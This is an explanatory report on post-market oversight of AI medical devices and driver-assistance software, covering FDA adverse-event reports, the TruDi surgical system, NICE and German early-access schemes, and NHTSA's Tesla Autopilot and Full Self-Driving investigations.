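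Some AI faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Babic and colleagues give the example of a program that tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. Any one of the other 70 could be among the 20% who wouldn't have the disease even if the program were accurate. The fault is obvious only when someone looks at all 100 cases together.

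Even a report about a suspected fault may not include enough information to tell whether AI contributed. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. It classed 108 (25%) as possibly related to AI and 148 (34%) as having too little information to decide. If the unclear cases are included, AI may have contributed to as many as 60% of the events.

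Researchers struggle to find the relevant reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the standard names for devices include no codes for AI, so its researchers had to sort many reports by hand. The codes for the type of problem also put ordinary programs and AI systems in the same category, according to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events for only 36 of the 691 devices in their study. The other 655 may be safe or rarely used, or they may make mistakes that nobody traces back to them.

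### The TruDi sinus surgery system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found that the FDA had received eight reports about it in roughly three years on the market, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. In 2021 Acclarent, the company that sold the system, announced it had added AI that identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events.

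At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to the reports. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients are suing and allege that the AI contributed to their injuries. One also claims that Acclarent was content with 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. A court order keeps the supporting documents secret.

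Reports rose ninefold, from about 2.7 a year before the update to about 25 a year afterwards, but this does not establish that AI caused the injuries. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the number of reports per operation did not change. The share of reports involving an injury changed little, from one in eight to about one in ten.

Reporting habits can also change. The FDA sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and news of a new feature or a lawsuit may lead people to report problems they would once have ignored. Medtronic's public reports about surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after it lost its exemption from public reporting. The change in reporting practice probably explains much of this rise, which was larger than TruDi's.

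Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during operations where something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any alleged injury. The company is right that the reports can't prove the system caused injuries, but they can't rule this out either, because they don't give the number of operations or compare software versions. A useful test would compare complications per operation with the old and new software, in similar patients, and check the position shown on the screen against the instrument's real position.

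Other companies have also judged reports about their own AI. Medtronic reviewed at least 16 reports that its AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. It concluded that the device had missed only one such event, and that some of the other reports came from data display problems. Medtronic would not fully explain what went wrong in each case, so outsiders can't check its conclusion.

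### Looking for harm instead of waiting for reports

Active surveillance follows a known group of users and records what happens to them. It provides the exposure data that MAUDE lacks, but it requires funding to track even the users who are not harmed.

| Method | What it can show | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reports | New or unusual failures, but no rates | Makers and hospitals, with FDA staff to read the reports | Missing events and disputed causes |
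| Section 522 study | Rates among the patients studied | The maker | The FDA must order and supervise each one |
| Registry | Rates and long-term outcomes for one kind of device | Governments, hospitals or makers | Outsiders may not see the results |
| Insurance and medical records | Rates across millions of patients | Mainly the government | Records may not identify the device |

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA order a maker to study certain devices after sale, including those whose failure would probably have serious consequences. The maker has 30 days to propose a plan and up to 15 months to start the study. The FDA ordered these studies for metal-on-metal hip implants, but only after DePuy's recall. A maker of AI software could release several updates before such a study began.

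*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) reports that the FDA considers its authority under section 522 limited and lacks the resources to expand surveillance studies under that section much. Coleman proposes concentrating monitoring on AI devices whose output gives objective grounds for concern. This would save money, but someone would still need enough data to identify those grounds.

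Registries can be cheap. According to Kirklin, federal agencies paid about $15 million over ten years for Intermacs, a registry of heart pump implants. Medicare pays hospitals nearly $200,000 for most HeartMate 3 implants, so a year of the registry cost about as much as eight operations. Hospitals must send the registry their data to be certified to implant the pumps, which prevents them from leaving out their worst results. But patients can't use the registry to compare hospitals, because the data are confidential.

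For drugs, the FDA has a much larger system called Sentinel, which grew out of a 2007 law. Insurers and health systems keep their own records in a common format. The FDA sends them a program to run, and they return the combined results without handing over patients' files. The agency can then see how many people took a drug and how many were later harmed.

After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Sentinel's pilot system showed that new users of dabigatran bled no more often than new users of warfarin, the older alternative. Doctors may have been quicker to report bleeding from the new drug because they already knew that warfarin caused it. A later FDA study of older patients, which adjusted for more differences between the groups, found less bleeding in the brain with dabigatran but more in the stomach and bowel. Adverse event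 reports alone could not have supported the findings of either study.

Devices are harder to track through insurance claims than drugs are, because a claim usually identifies the exact drug but may record only that a patient had a hip replacement. A 2013 FDA rule introduced unique device identifiers, which are codes that identify the maker and the model or version, and may include a serial or batch number. These codes are useful for surveillance only if hospitals enter them in patients' records, and insurance claims have traditionally had no place for them. For AI, the record would also need to show which software version was running on the day the device was used.

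Progress towards a Sentinel for devices has been slow. Medtech Insight's *MDIC Snags $3m For FDA Real-World Evidence Coordinating Center* described the FDA's first award in 2016 for a centre to develop a national evaluation system. In 2023 that centre, NESTcc, was still choosing a partner for its active surveillance programme.

### Who should monitor AI in hospitals

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a project with an advisory group of US hospitals, more than 12 months of data from devices in use, independent evaluation reports and public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027. If a full year of data collection follows, complete results will not be available before spring 2028.

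ECRI's work with the FDA could provide the rates that MAUDE can't, but the hospitals that volunteer will probably have more staff and better data than most, and the devices may perform worse elsewhere. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, named no hospitals and gave no contract value when he described the work in November.

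ECRI also gathers voluntary reports, and in August it extended its problem reporting network to AI tools, including those that are not medical devices. Nearly a third of the 124 people it surveyed, all responsible for safety and quality in healthcare, had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, according to AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care*. Staff therefore notice some errors, but the survey is too small to show how common they are.

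The contract doesn't settle who should do this work for every other hospital. Until 1 December 2025, the FDA accepted comments on monitoring AI devices (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*), and it received more than 100. MedTech Dive found that makers mostly opposed new duties for all devices. The trade association AdvaMed argued that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance. Another industry group suggested that AI models that don't change by themselves might need no monitoring. That is hard to accept, because a fixed model can still perform worse when a hospital's patients or scanners change.

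Hospitals and surgeons replied that makers should monitor the devices. Many hospitals, especially small rural ones, lack the staff to do so, and they can't examine how the models work. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* proposes duties that increase with a device's risk, from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance. It also proposes adding fields to the FDA's report form for unstable output and for differences between the training data and real patients. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report such changes every three months, but concede that a maker may not know that a hospital's patients have changed.

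A single hospital would often struggle to detect a decline in its software's accuracy even if it had the staff. Suppose it sees 200 patients a year with a certain disease, and the software misses 10% of them, or 20. If the miss rate rises to 13%, the software misses 26, an increase that could easily happen by chance. Across 50 such hospitals, the count would rise from 1,000 to 1,300, far more than chance could explain. Makers are therefore better placed to detect a decline, because they can combine data from many hospitals. An independent body could do this instead if makers aren't trusted to judge their own products. Either way, hospitals have to supply the final diagnoses, because the software's output does not show which patients it missed.

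Hospitals also have to act on the monitoring results. Schabacker advises them to decide who has the authority to take a device offline before they buy it. Health Data Management adds that somebody must be responsible for deciding when it is safe to use again.

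## Authorisation that lapses unless evidence arrives

A regulator that finds a fault through monitoring still has to act on it, and the maker has little reason to help. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited authorisation for AI devices. This shifts some of the work to the maker, which has to supply the missing evidence before the authorisation lapses.

Schemes of this kind already cover new drugs in the United States, health apps in Germany and AI tools in England, where the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what to use. They differ most in what happens when the evidence doesn't arrive.

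| | US accelerated approval | German health apps | NICE early-use guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | An effect on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict benefit | Safety and data protection, with early data that make a benefit plausible | Plausible potential to meet a need and be worth the money |
| Evidence owed | A trial that confirms the benefit | A comparative study that shows a benefit | Answers to listed questions, mostly from routine use |
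| Deadline | Set for each drug | 12 months, with up to 12 more | Usually three years |
| Who pays meanwhile | Public and private insurers | Statutory health insurers | The NHS pays for the tool, and the company finds money for the studies |
| If no evidence arrives | The FDA may start withdrawal proceedings | The app leaves the list | NICE may withdraw its recommendation |

### Accelerated approval of drugs

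The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, when people with AIDS were dying while they waited for new drugs. A drug qualifies if it treats a serious condition, offers an advantage over existing treatments and improves a surrogate endpoint, which is a measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for something patients care about, such as living longer. The maker can then sell the drug at full price, but usually has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit.

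Many of these trials finish late. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 drug applications with accelerated approval still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its planned completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on drugs whose trials were overdue.

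Even completed trials often fail to show a benefit. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in 2024 on 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, trials had shown that 20 (43%) helped patients live longer or better. Yet the FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, in some cases because the drug had improved another surrogate measure in the confirmatory trial. Ten had been withdrawn, and decisions on the other seven were pending.

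The drugs outside the 43% may still have helped patients. In some trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide a real gain in survival. But accelerated approval was supposed to settle whether the drugs worked, and for more than half of these uses it had not.

### Makena, from approval to withdrawal

Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial with 463 women. About 37% of those who received the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. Birth before 37 weeks was a surrogate for the babies' health, which the drug was meant to improve. The rate in the placebo group was much higher than researchers had expected, which may have made the drug look more effective than it was.

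The confirmatory trial had begun before approval but did not finish until 2018. Few American women wanted to risk getting a placebo when their doctor could prescribe the drug, so more than three quarters of the 1,708 participants came from other countries, mainly Russia and Ukraine. In 2019 the company announced that the drug had made no difference. About 11% of the women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and serious complications in newborns were about as common with the drug as without it.

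Makena stayed on sale for another four years. In October 2019 the FDA's outside advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the maker asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The maker argued that the new trial had enrolled women at lower risk than the original trial had, and that the drug might still help women at high risk. This was possible, but after eleven years on the market the maker could not show it. The advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. In March 2023 the maker offered to withdraw Makena but wanted time to wind down sales. The FDA refused and ended the approval in April.

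Congress had changed the law in December 2022, while the case was still open. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which would make it less difficult to recruit patients once a drug is on sale. It must set the trial's conditions, such as a target completion date, by the time of approval. Companies must report progress about every six months, and the FDA can penalise those that don't pursue their trials diligently. A faster withdrawal procedure replaces the formal hearing with written notice, a meeting, a written appeal and public comment.

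These powers address several causes of the delay in the Makena case, though accelerated approval still doesn't expire. If a maker fails to run its trial, the FDA has grounds to withdraw approval, but the drug stays on sale until officials decide to act and complete the procedure.

### Germany's fast track for health apps

German doctors have been able to prescribe certain health apps since 2020, for conditions such as depression, back pain and tinnitus. Statutory insurers, which cover about nine in ten residents, must pay for any app in an official directory kept by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices. To be listed, an app must be a certified medical device and meet rules on safety, data protection and compatibility with other systems. If its maker can already prove that the app improves patients' health or care, the listing is permanent. If the maker has only early data and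 a plan for a proper study, the app can be listed provisionally for 12 months, which the institute can extend by up to 12 more.

At the end of this period, the institute either makes the listing permanent or removes the app. The maker can apply again with new evidence but cannot have a second trial period. It therefore cannot keep the app listed by leaving the study unfinished, whereas a drug maker might keep a drug on the market that way.

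According to the national association of statutory insurers, 68 apps had entered the directory by the end of 2024. Only 12 had proved a benefit when they entered, so the other 56 began on trial. Fewer than a dozen apps had left the directory, so even if all of them had failed their trials, most of the 56 had either been confirmed or were still gathering evidence. Insurers had spent about €234 million on apps since the start.

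The insurers object mainly to the price. For the first year, a maker can set its own price, within limits, whether or not it has proved a benefit. These prices recently averaged more than €500, usually for three months' use, and negotiated prices have typically been less than half that. Suppose 5,000 patients use a new app at €500 each in its first year and the study then fails. The insurers will have spent €2.5 million on an app that doesn't work, and the company keeps the money. The association wants proof of benefit before listing and a negotiated price from the first day.

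Requiring proof before listing would end the early access the scheme exists to provide. Negotiating the price from the first day would preserve that access and leave insurers with less of the cost of failure. Small companies reply that they need the early income to pay for their studies. A lower provisional price with a bonus for success could give them some of that income and would also reward good evidence.

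A firm deadline also affects the kind of evidence makers produce. Many studies of these apps compare patients who use the app with patients who are waiting for it. Both groups know which one they are in, so hope or disappointment can influence how they rate their own symptoms. Such studies are quick and likely to succeed, which makes them very attractive to a company with 12 months to save its product.

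### NICE and the AI tools

NICE's scheme controls recommendations and funding, not sale. The tools it assesses already have regulatory approval, so a tool that loses its recommendation can still be sold legally. NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments* sets out the entry test, in which a committee decides whether the tool has "plausible potential" to meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and whether the NHS can manage the risks of using it early. The committee must be more confident of the tool's value if early use would involve large costs that the NHS could not recover. If a tool passes, the NHS can pay for it from its core budget, but should use it only while somebody is collecting the required evidence.

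The company has to arrange funding for that work. NICE checks its progress after six months and after a year, and then annually. It can withdraw a recommendation at any stage, for example if the company stops taking part or the planned studies won't answer the essential questions.

In March 2026, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026) set the terms for assessing seven tools that mark suspicious areas on a prostate scan, leaving the final decision to a radiologist. The NHS is short of specialist radiologists, and from October 2021 to June 2024, only 29% of urological referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis did so within 28 days. Three of the tools were already in use in some NHS hospitals before NICE asked for evidence.

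NICE published its draft guidance on AI tools for spotting prostate cancer on 23 October 2026, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026) reports that the draft lets the NHS fund five of the tools for two years while their makers gather evidence, and asks for more research on the other two. The makers of the five must show how accurate their tools are in ordinary hospitals and measure the effects on the number of biopsies, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' outcomes.

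Two years is less than NICE's usual limit of three. NICE allowed four years for five AI tools that look for growths in the bowel, according to pharmaphorum's *NICE backs five AI tools for bowel cancer screening*. A shorter period limits the harm from a mistake, and it should be long enough to count biopsies and measure waiting times. But two years of data can't show whether the prostate tools save lives, because almost everyone diagnosed at the earliest stage lives at least five years anyway. At reassessment, NICE will have to infer longer lives from better or faster diagnosis, so it will again be relying on a surrogate. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology, told the Science Media Centre that good performance in spotting abnormalities is different from evidence that patients do better, and that the evidence is still limited.

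NICE usually recommends at least one tool from each group it evaluates, but it is more selective about individual products. *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES*, by Harmala, Unwin and colleagues, covers all of NICE's evaluations of digital technology since 2010, most of them for early use. Of the 27 that NICE had published, 23 (85%) recommended at least one tool for early or routine use. *LEARNING WHILE USING*, by Wong and McArthur, covers the 12 early assessments published in the year to June 2026. Eleven recommended at least one tool, but together they recommended only 41 of the 89 tools assessed (46%). Makers therefore face a real chance of refusal at entry.

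Whether they face one later is less clear. *NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) found that NICE had published 21 early assessments by May 2025 and that no company had finished collecting its evidence. Lovell and colleagues, who carry out assessments for NICE, expected the first reassessments in 2026. They warn that the agreements contain no quality standards for the data and no clear penalty for poor work, apart from a higher risk of a negative verdict at the end. They fear a repeat of what happened with cancer drugs in England, where makers often failed to deliver the data they had agreed to collect.

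A lack of funding is part of the problem. The only round of public funding for these studies had supported seven projects, according to Lovell and colleagues, while 19 of the 21 assessments had called for more evidence. A small company that wins a recommendation but can't afford its study may reach the deadline with little to submit. NICE would then have to either take a possibly useful tool away from hospitals that like it or accept weak evidence.

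### Why removal is hard

By the time the evidence arrives, a product has people who want to keep it. The FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer in 2008, and later trials found that it did not help these patients live longer. At a 2011 hearing, women who believed the drug was keeping them alive asked the FDA not to end that approval. They could not know how they would have done without the drug, but they could speak for themselves, while nobody could identify the patients whom the side effects had harmed for no benefit. The FDA revoked the approval that November, almost a year after proposing to do so.

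The maker also has revenue to protect. Each month of delay brings more sales, which can pay for lawyers, experts and further analyses of the data. The regulator's staff gain nothing comparable by finishing sooner.

The cost of giving up an AI tool is easy to overlook when a hospital adopts it. The hospital has to train staff, connect the software to its other systems and change how it handles patients. Lovell and colleagues point out that the NHS is unlikely to recover these costs if it stops using a tool, and that removal may add further costs. Suppose a tool costs a hospital 100 a year and provides benefits worth 90. The hospital loses 10 a year and should never have bought it. But if removing the tool would cost 30, the hospital would need three years to recover that money. A tool that would fail the test for new products can therefore pass the test for existing ones, which gives its maker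 a reason to make it hard to remove.

### Expiry by default and withdrawal by proof

If permission ends by default, the maker has to produce evidence to stay on the market, whereas the regulator has to build a case for removal if permission continues by default. The choice of default affects whether anyone collects the evidence at all.

Suppose a company expects sales worth 1,000 in the years after its trial is due. The trial costs 60 and has a 50% chance of success, and if the trial fails, the product leaves the market at once. Running the trial is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 60 = 440 to the company. If permission ends without evidence, skipping the trial is worth nothing, so the company runs it. If the product can stay until the regulator proves that it doesn't work, skipping the trial is worth up to 1,000, so the company has a strong incentive to delay it.

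A regulator without automatic expiry can still get the trial done by threatening to remove products whose makers don't complete it. For the threat to work in this example, the company has to believe there is at least a 56% chance of prompt removal. Before 2022, the FDA's record on overdue trials gave drug makers little reason to believe this. The agency's new powers should make companies think removal is more likely, but only if it uses them.

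However, expiry by default puts good products at risk. In 2003 the FDA granted accelerated approval to Iressa, a drug for advanced lung cancer. A large trial then found no overall gain in survival, and in 2005 the agency restricted the drug mainly to patients who were already benefiting from it. This stopped most new use, whereas a rule that cut off everyone would have harmed some of the patients it was helping. Researchers meanwhile discovered that Iressa works well against tumours with a particular mutation, and in 2015 the FDA approved it for patients with such tumours.

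The threat of expiry also has to be believable. If the authority can extend a deadline whenever it likes, popular products will get extension after extension, and in practice they will be withdrawn only if someone proves they should be. Germany's limit of one extra year prevents this. NICE has more discretion, because although its recommendations for early use are temporary, it can allow longer periods in exceptional circumstances and decide whether to withdraw a recommendation before reassessment.

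Ending payment is often easier than ending permission to sell. In 2022 Medicare decided to cover Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug with accelerated approval, only for patients in clinical trials. Few patients could afford the drug themselves, and its maker discontinued it in 2024 without the FDA having to withdraw approval. A payer has this power only if it buys a large share of the product, as Medicare and the NHS do. Refusing to pay would have much less effect on a cheap product that millions of people buy for themselves.

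### The case for early access

The best argument for all these schemes is that patients can lose a great deal by waiting. Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, received accelerated approval in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts and cleared many of the abnormal cells from their bone marrow. Before imatinib, the disease killed most patients within several years. In a later trial, about 83% of those who started on the drug were alive ten years later. Many more patients would have died if regulators had held the drug back until survival data were complete.

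Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that cancer drugs that earned regular approval in recent years typically did so 3.6 years after accelerated approval. Patients could get the drugs that work roughly that much earlier, and many people with advanced cancer would not live long enough to wait. But imatinib's effects were large and quick to appear, and patients had few good alternatives, whereas Makena's effect on the surrogate came from one trial with an odd placebo group. Most of the women who took Makena would have had a healthy baby without it.

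For AI tools, the argument is more about money and staff time. Lovell and colleagues explain that waiting for firm evidence leaves the financial risk with the company, but patients miss out if the tool turns out to be good. Early use moves the risk to the health service, and therefore to other patients, whose care the same money could have paid for. Lovell and colleagues add that a low-risk tool used on huge numbers of people can do as much total harm as a risky drug that few people take. Low risk per use therefore doesn't guarantee that NICE's lighter test is safe.

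Supporters can also treat early access as proof that a product works. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) quotes Amy Rylance of the charity Prostate Cancer UK as saying that the five prostate tools mean men "can get a faster and more accurate diagnosis". She may well be right, but the two years of NHS use are meant to test that claim. If hospitals and patients already consider it settled, a disappointing result in 2028 will be much harder to act on.

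## Driver assistance: sale without approval, then crash reports and recalls

A new car in the United States can be sold without official approval, whereas a health app in Germany or an AI tool in England has to pass at least a light test before the health system pays for it. Under a 1966 law, carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, tests some cars after they go on sale, and can order a recall if a car doesn't meet a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk.

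Self-certification works reasonably well for a seat belt, because a standard sets the force it must withstand and any good laboratory can test whether it does. No comparable federal standard sets how well software must steer a car or how closely it must watch the driver. A carmaker can therefore put such software into millions of cars without breaking a rule, and NHTSA has to look for defects by studying what happens on the road.

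### Driver assistance and automated driving

The engineering society SAE International divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Driver assistance here means Level 2, where the system steers and controls the speed but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system, and so is the version of Full Self-Driving that Tesla sells to car owners, despite its name.

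Automated driving covers Levels 3 to 5, where the system does all the driving under certain conditions. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

### The crash reporting order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires named manufacturers, developers and operators to report certain crashes. Before then, the agency learned of such crashes late and inconsistently. The current rules, set out in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, took effect on 16 June 2025.

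| | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| When the system must have been on | At any time in the 30 seconds before the crash | The same |
| What makes a crash reportable | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | The same, plus a vehicle towed away or property damage above a threshold |
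| Deadline | Five days after the company learns of a severe crash | Five days for severe crashes, monthly for lesser ones |

The 30-second rule matters because these systems often switch off just before an impact. Without it, a company could truthfully report that the driver was in control at the moment of the crash.

NHTSA has amended the order three times, in 2021, 2023 and 2025. Companies originally had one day to report a severe crash and ten days to update the report. The third amendment set the five-day deadline, ended most duplicate reports by different companies, and dropped routine updates with nothing new. It also added the damage threshold for automated cars and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes solely because a vehicle was towed. These changes reduce paperwork, but a fall in reports after June 2025 may mean only that fewer crashes qualify.

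### Why the counts can't rank carmakers

Companies don't have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. Without those figures, you can't work out a crash rate from the number of crash reports, and a maker with many reports may just have more cars. Medical device reports have the same limitation.

Mileage data alone wouldn't solve the problem, because some makers learn about far more of their crashes than others. A car with a good data link can send its maker a crash report within minutes. If the car has no such link, the maker may learn about the crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

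Suppose drivers use one maker's system for a billion miles and have 200 reportable crashes. The maker learns of 80% of them and files 160 reports. Drivers use a second maker's system for 200 million miles and have 60 reportable crashes. That maker learns of 20% of them and files 12 reports. The second system has the higher crash rate, at 0.30 per million miles against 0.20. But the first looks worse because it has 13 times as many reports, and it still has more per million miles, at 0.16 against 0.06.

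Even Tesla, whose cars send unusually detailed data, misses crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) explains that the company mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device has fired, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. A damaged antenna or weak phone signal can also keep the data from reaching Tesla. Tesla's published crash rates count only crashes in which such a device fired. The Office of Senator Markey (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA in June that Tesla's claims to be far safer than human drivers rest on weak and misleading analysis.

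Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Outsiders would need the software version to judge whether an update had made a system safer. The reports are more useful as leads, and NHTSA has opened several investigations because of them.

### The Autopilot investigation

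NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas and emergency vehicles stopped on the road. Fortune (2022) reported that by June 2022 the agency had found 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, in which 15 people were injured and one died. Most of the cars had warned their drivers just before impact. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the crash.

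The agency then widened its review to 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot had allegedly been on. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) gives the results. Investigators set aside 489 crashes, for example because the data were too thin or another driver was at fault. They put the other 467 into three groups:

- in 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard;
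- in 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery road;
- in 111, the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently without noticing, and the car left its lane.

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. Investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the crashes, and it was at least five seconds in 59 and more than ten in 19. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 156 metres in five seconds, and the British Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 96 metres from that speed. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable data, drivers who had satisfied Tesla's attention checks braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

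This does not show that Autopilot made crashes more likely. Attentive drivers avoid most crashes of this kind, so many of the drivers who do crash this way will have been inattentive, even in ordinary cars. NHTSA had no reliable crash rate for Autopilot and said it did not rely on a simple comparison of report counts.

NHTSA's comparison of Autopilot with other makers' systems is better evidence of a defect. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, most of the other systems it tested paused and then resumed. Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. The agency concluded that Tesla had combined a capable system with unusually weak checks on the driver. It also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

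### The recall of two million cars

NHTSA presented its findings to Tesla in late 2023. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) records that the company decided on 5 December to issue a recall to settle the matter, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". Tesla maintained that the driver is responsible for the car whenever Autopilot's steering is on, but it accepted that in some circumstances its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

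The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Tesla with Autopilot in the country. Tesla sent the new software over the air, so owners did not have to visit a garage. Depending on the car's hardware, the update made warnings more prominent, simplified switching the system on and off, and added checks on the driver when the car was off motorways or near traffic lights. It also suspended drivers from using the system if they repeatedly failed to pay attention.

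The update spread quickly. Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7% of the cars had it by the first report, in spring 2024, and 98.8% by the end of 2025. Conventional recalls often leave a quarter or more of the cars unrepaired. But the recall came 28 months after NHTSA opened its investigation, so the fast update shortened only the last stage of the process.

### Did the update work?

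On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened another into whether the recall had solved the problem. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of the same three kinds in cars that already had the update, as well as worrying results from the agency's first tests. Tesla had also told the agency that part of the remedy worked only if the owner opted in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. This seriously weakens a remedy for misuse, because the drivers it is meant to restrain are the most likely to refuse or reverse it.

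It isn't possible to tell from the 20 crashes whether the update helped. They average between four and five a month over four and a half months, compared with about 18 a month in the year to August 2023, for which NHTSA's review had found 216 crashes in the three groups. But cars received the update gradually, investigators had had little time to find the later crashes, and nobody outside Tesla knew how many miles drivers had covered with Autopilot on.

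In 2025 NHTSA also opened an audit of Tesla's reporting after finding that the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) lists the reports in question and asks about database failures and faulty communication modules in the cars. Tesla had already told the agency that a data collection problem caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem. Its full answer was due on 21 November 2025. If Tesla's explanation is correct, it was not hiding crashes, but investigators would still have undercounted recent ones.

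### Full Self-Driving

A separate investigation suggests that late reports may also delay repairs. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining four crashes in which Full Self-Driving had been on in glare, fog or other poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine such crashes, including a fatal one in November 2023. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and started work on a software improvement the next day. It might have started earlier if it had learned of the crash sooner.

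Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and found that the improvement might have made a difference in three. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The agency also suspected that crashes were underreported, because Tesla could not consistently identify those in which the system had been on. NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis, the more detailed stage that often precedes a recall.

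Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports on a separate investigation of 58 incidents in which cars using the system ran red lights or broke other traffic laws. Electrek reported that this investigation, the visibility investigation and the audit were all open when the visibility investigation moved up a stage.

| NHTSA inquiry into Tesla | Opened | Cars | Position in late 2026 |
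|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the Autopilot recall worked | 2024 | 2.03 million | Apparently still open |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | 2024 | 3.2 million | Engineering analysis since March |
| Late crash reports | 2025 | Not applicable | Open in March, no known outcome |
| Full Self-Driving and traffic laws | 2025 | 2.9 million | Open in March, no known outcome |
| Moving parked cars by phone | 2025 | 2.6 million | Closed in April |
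| Unexpected braking | 2022 | 695,000 | Closed in July |

TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) covers a crash in Texas that killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that driver assistance was on, which is a reason to investigate but not proof. Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) reports that in October NHTSA was reviewing a petition about roughly 1,000 of Tesla's own robotaxis.

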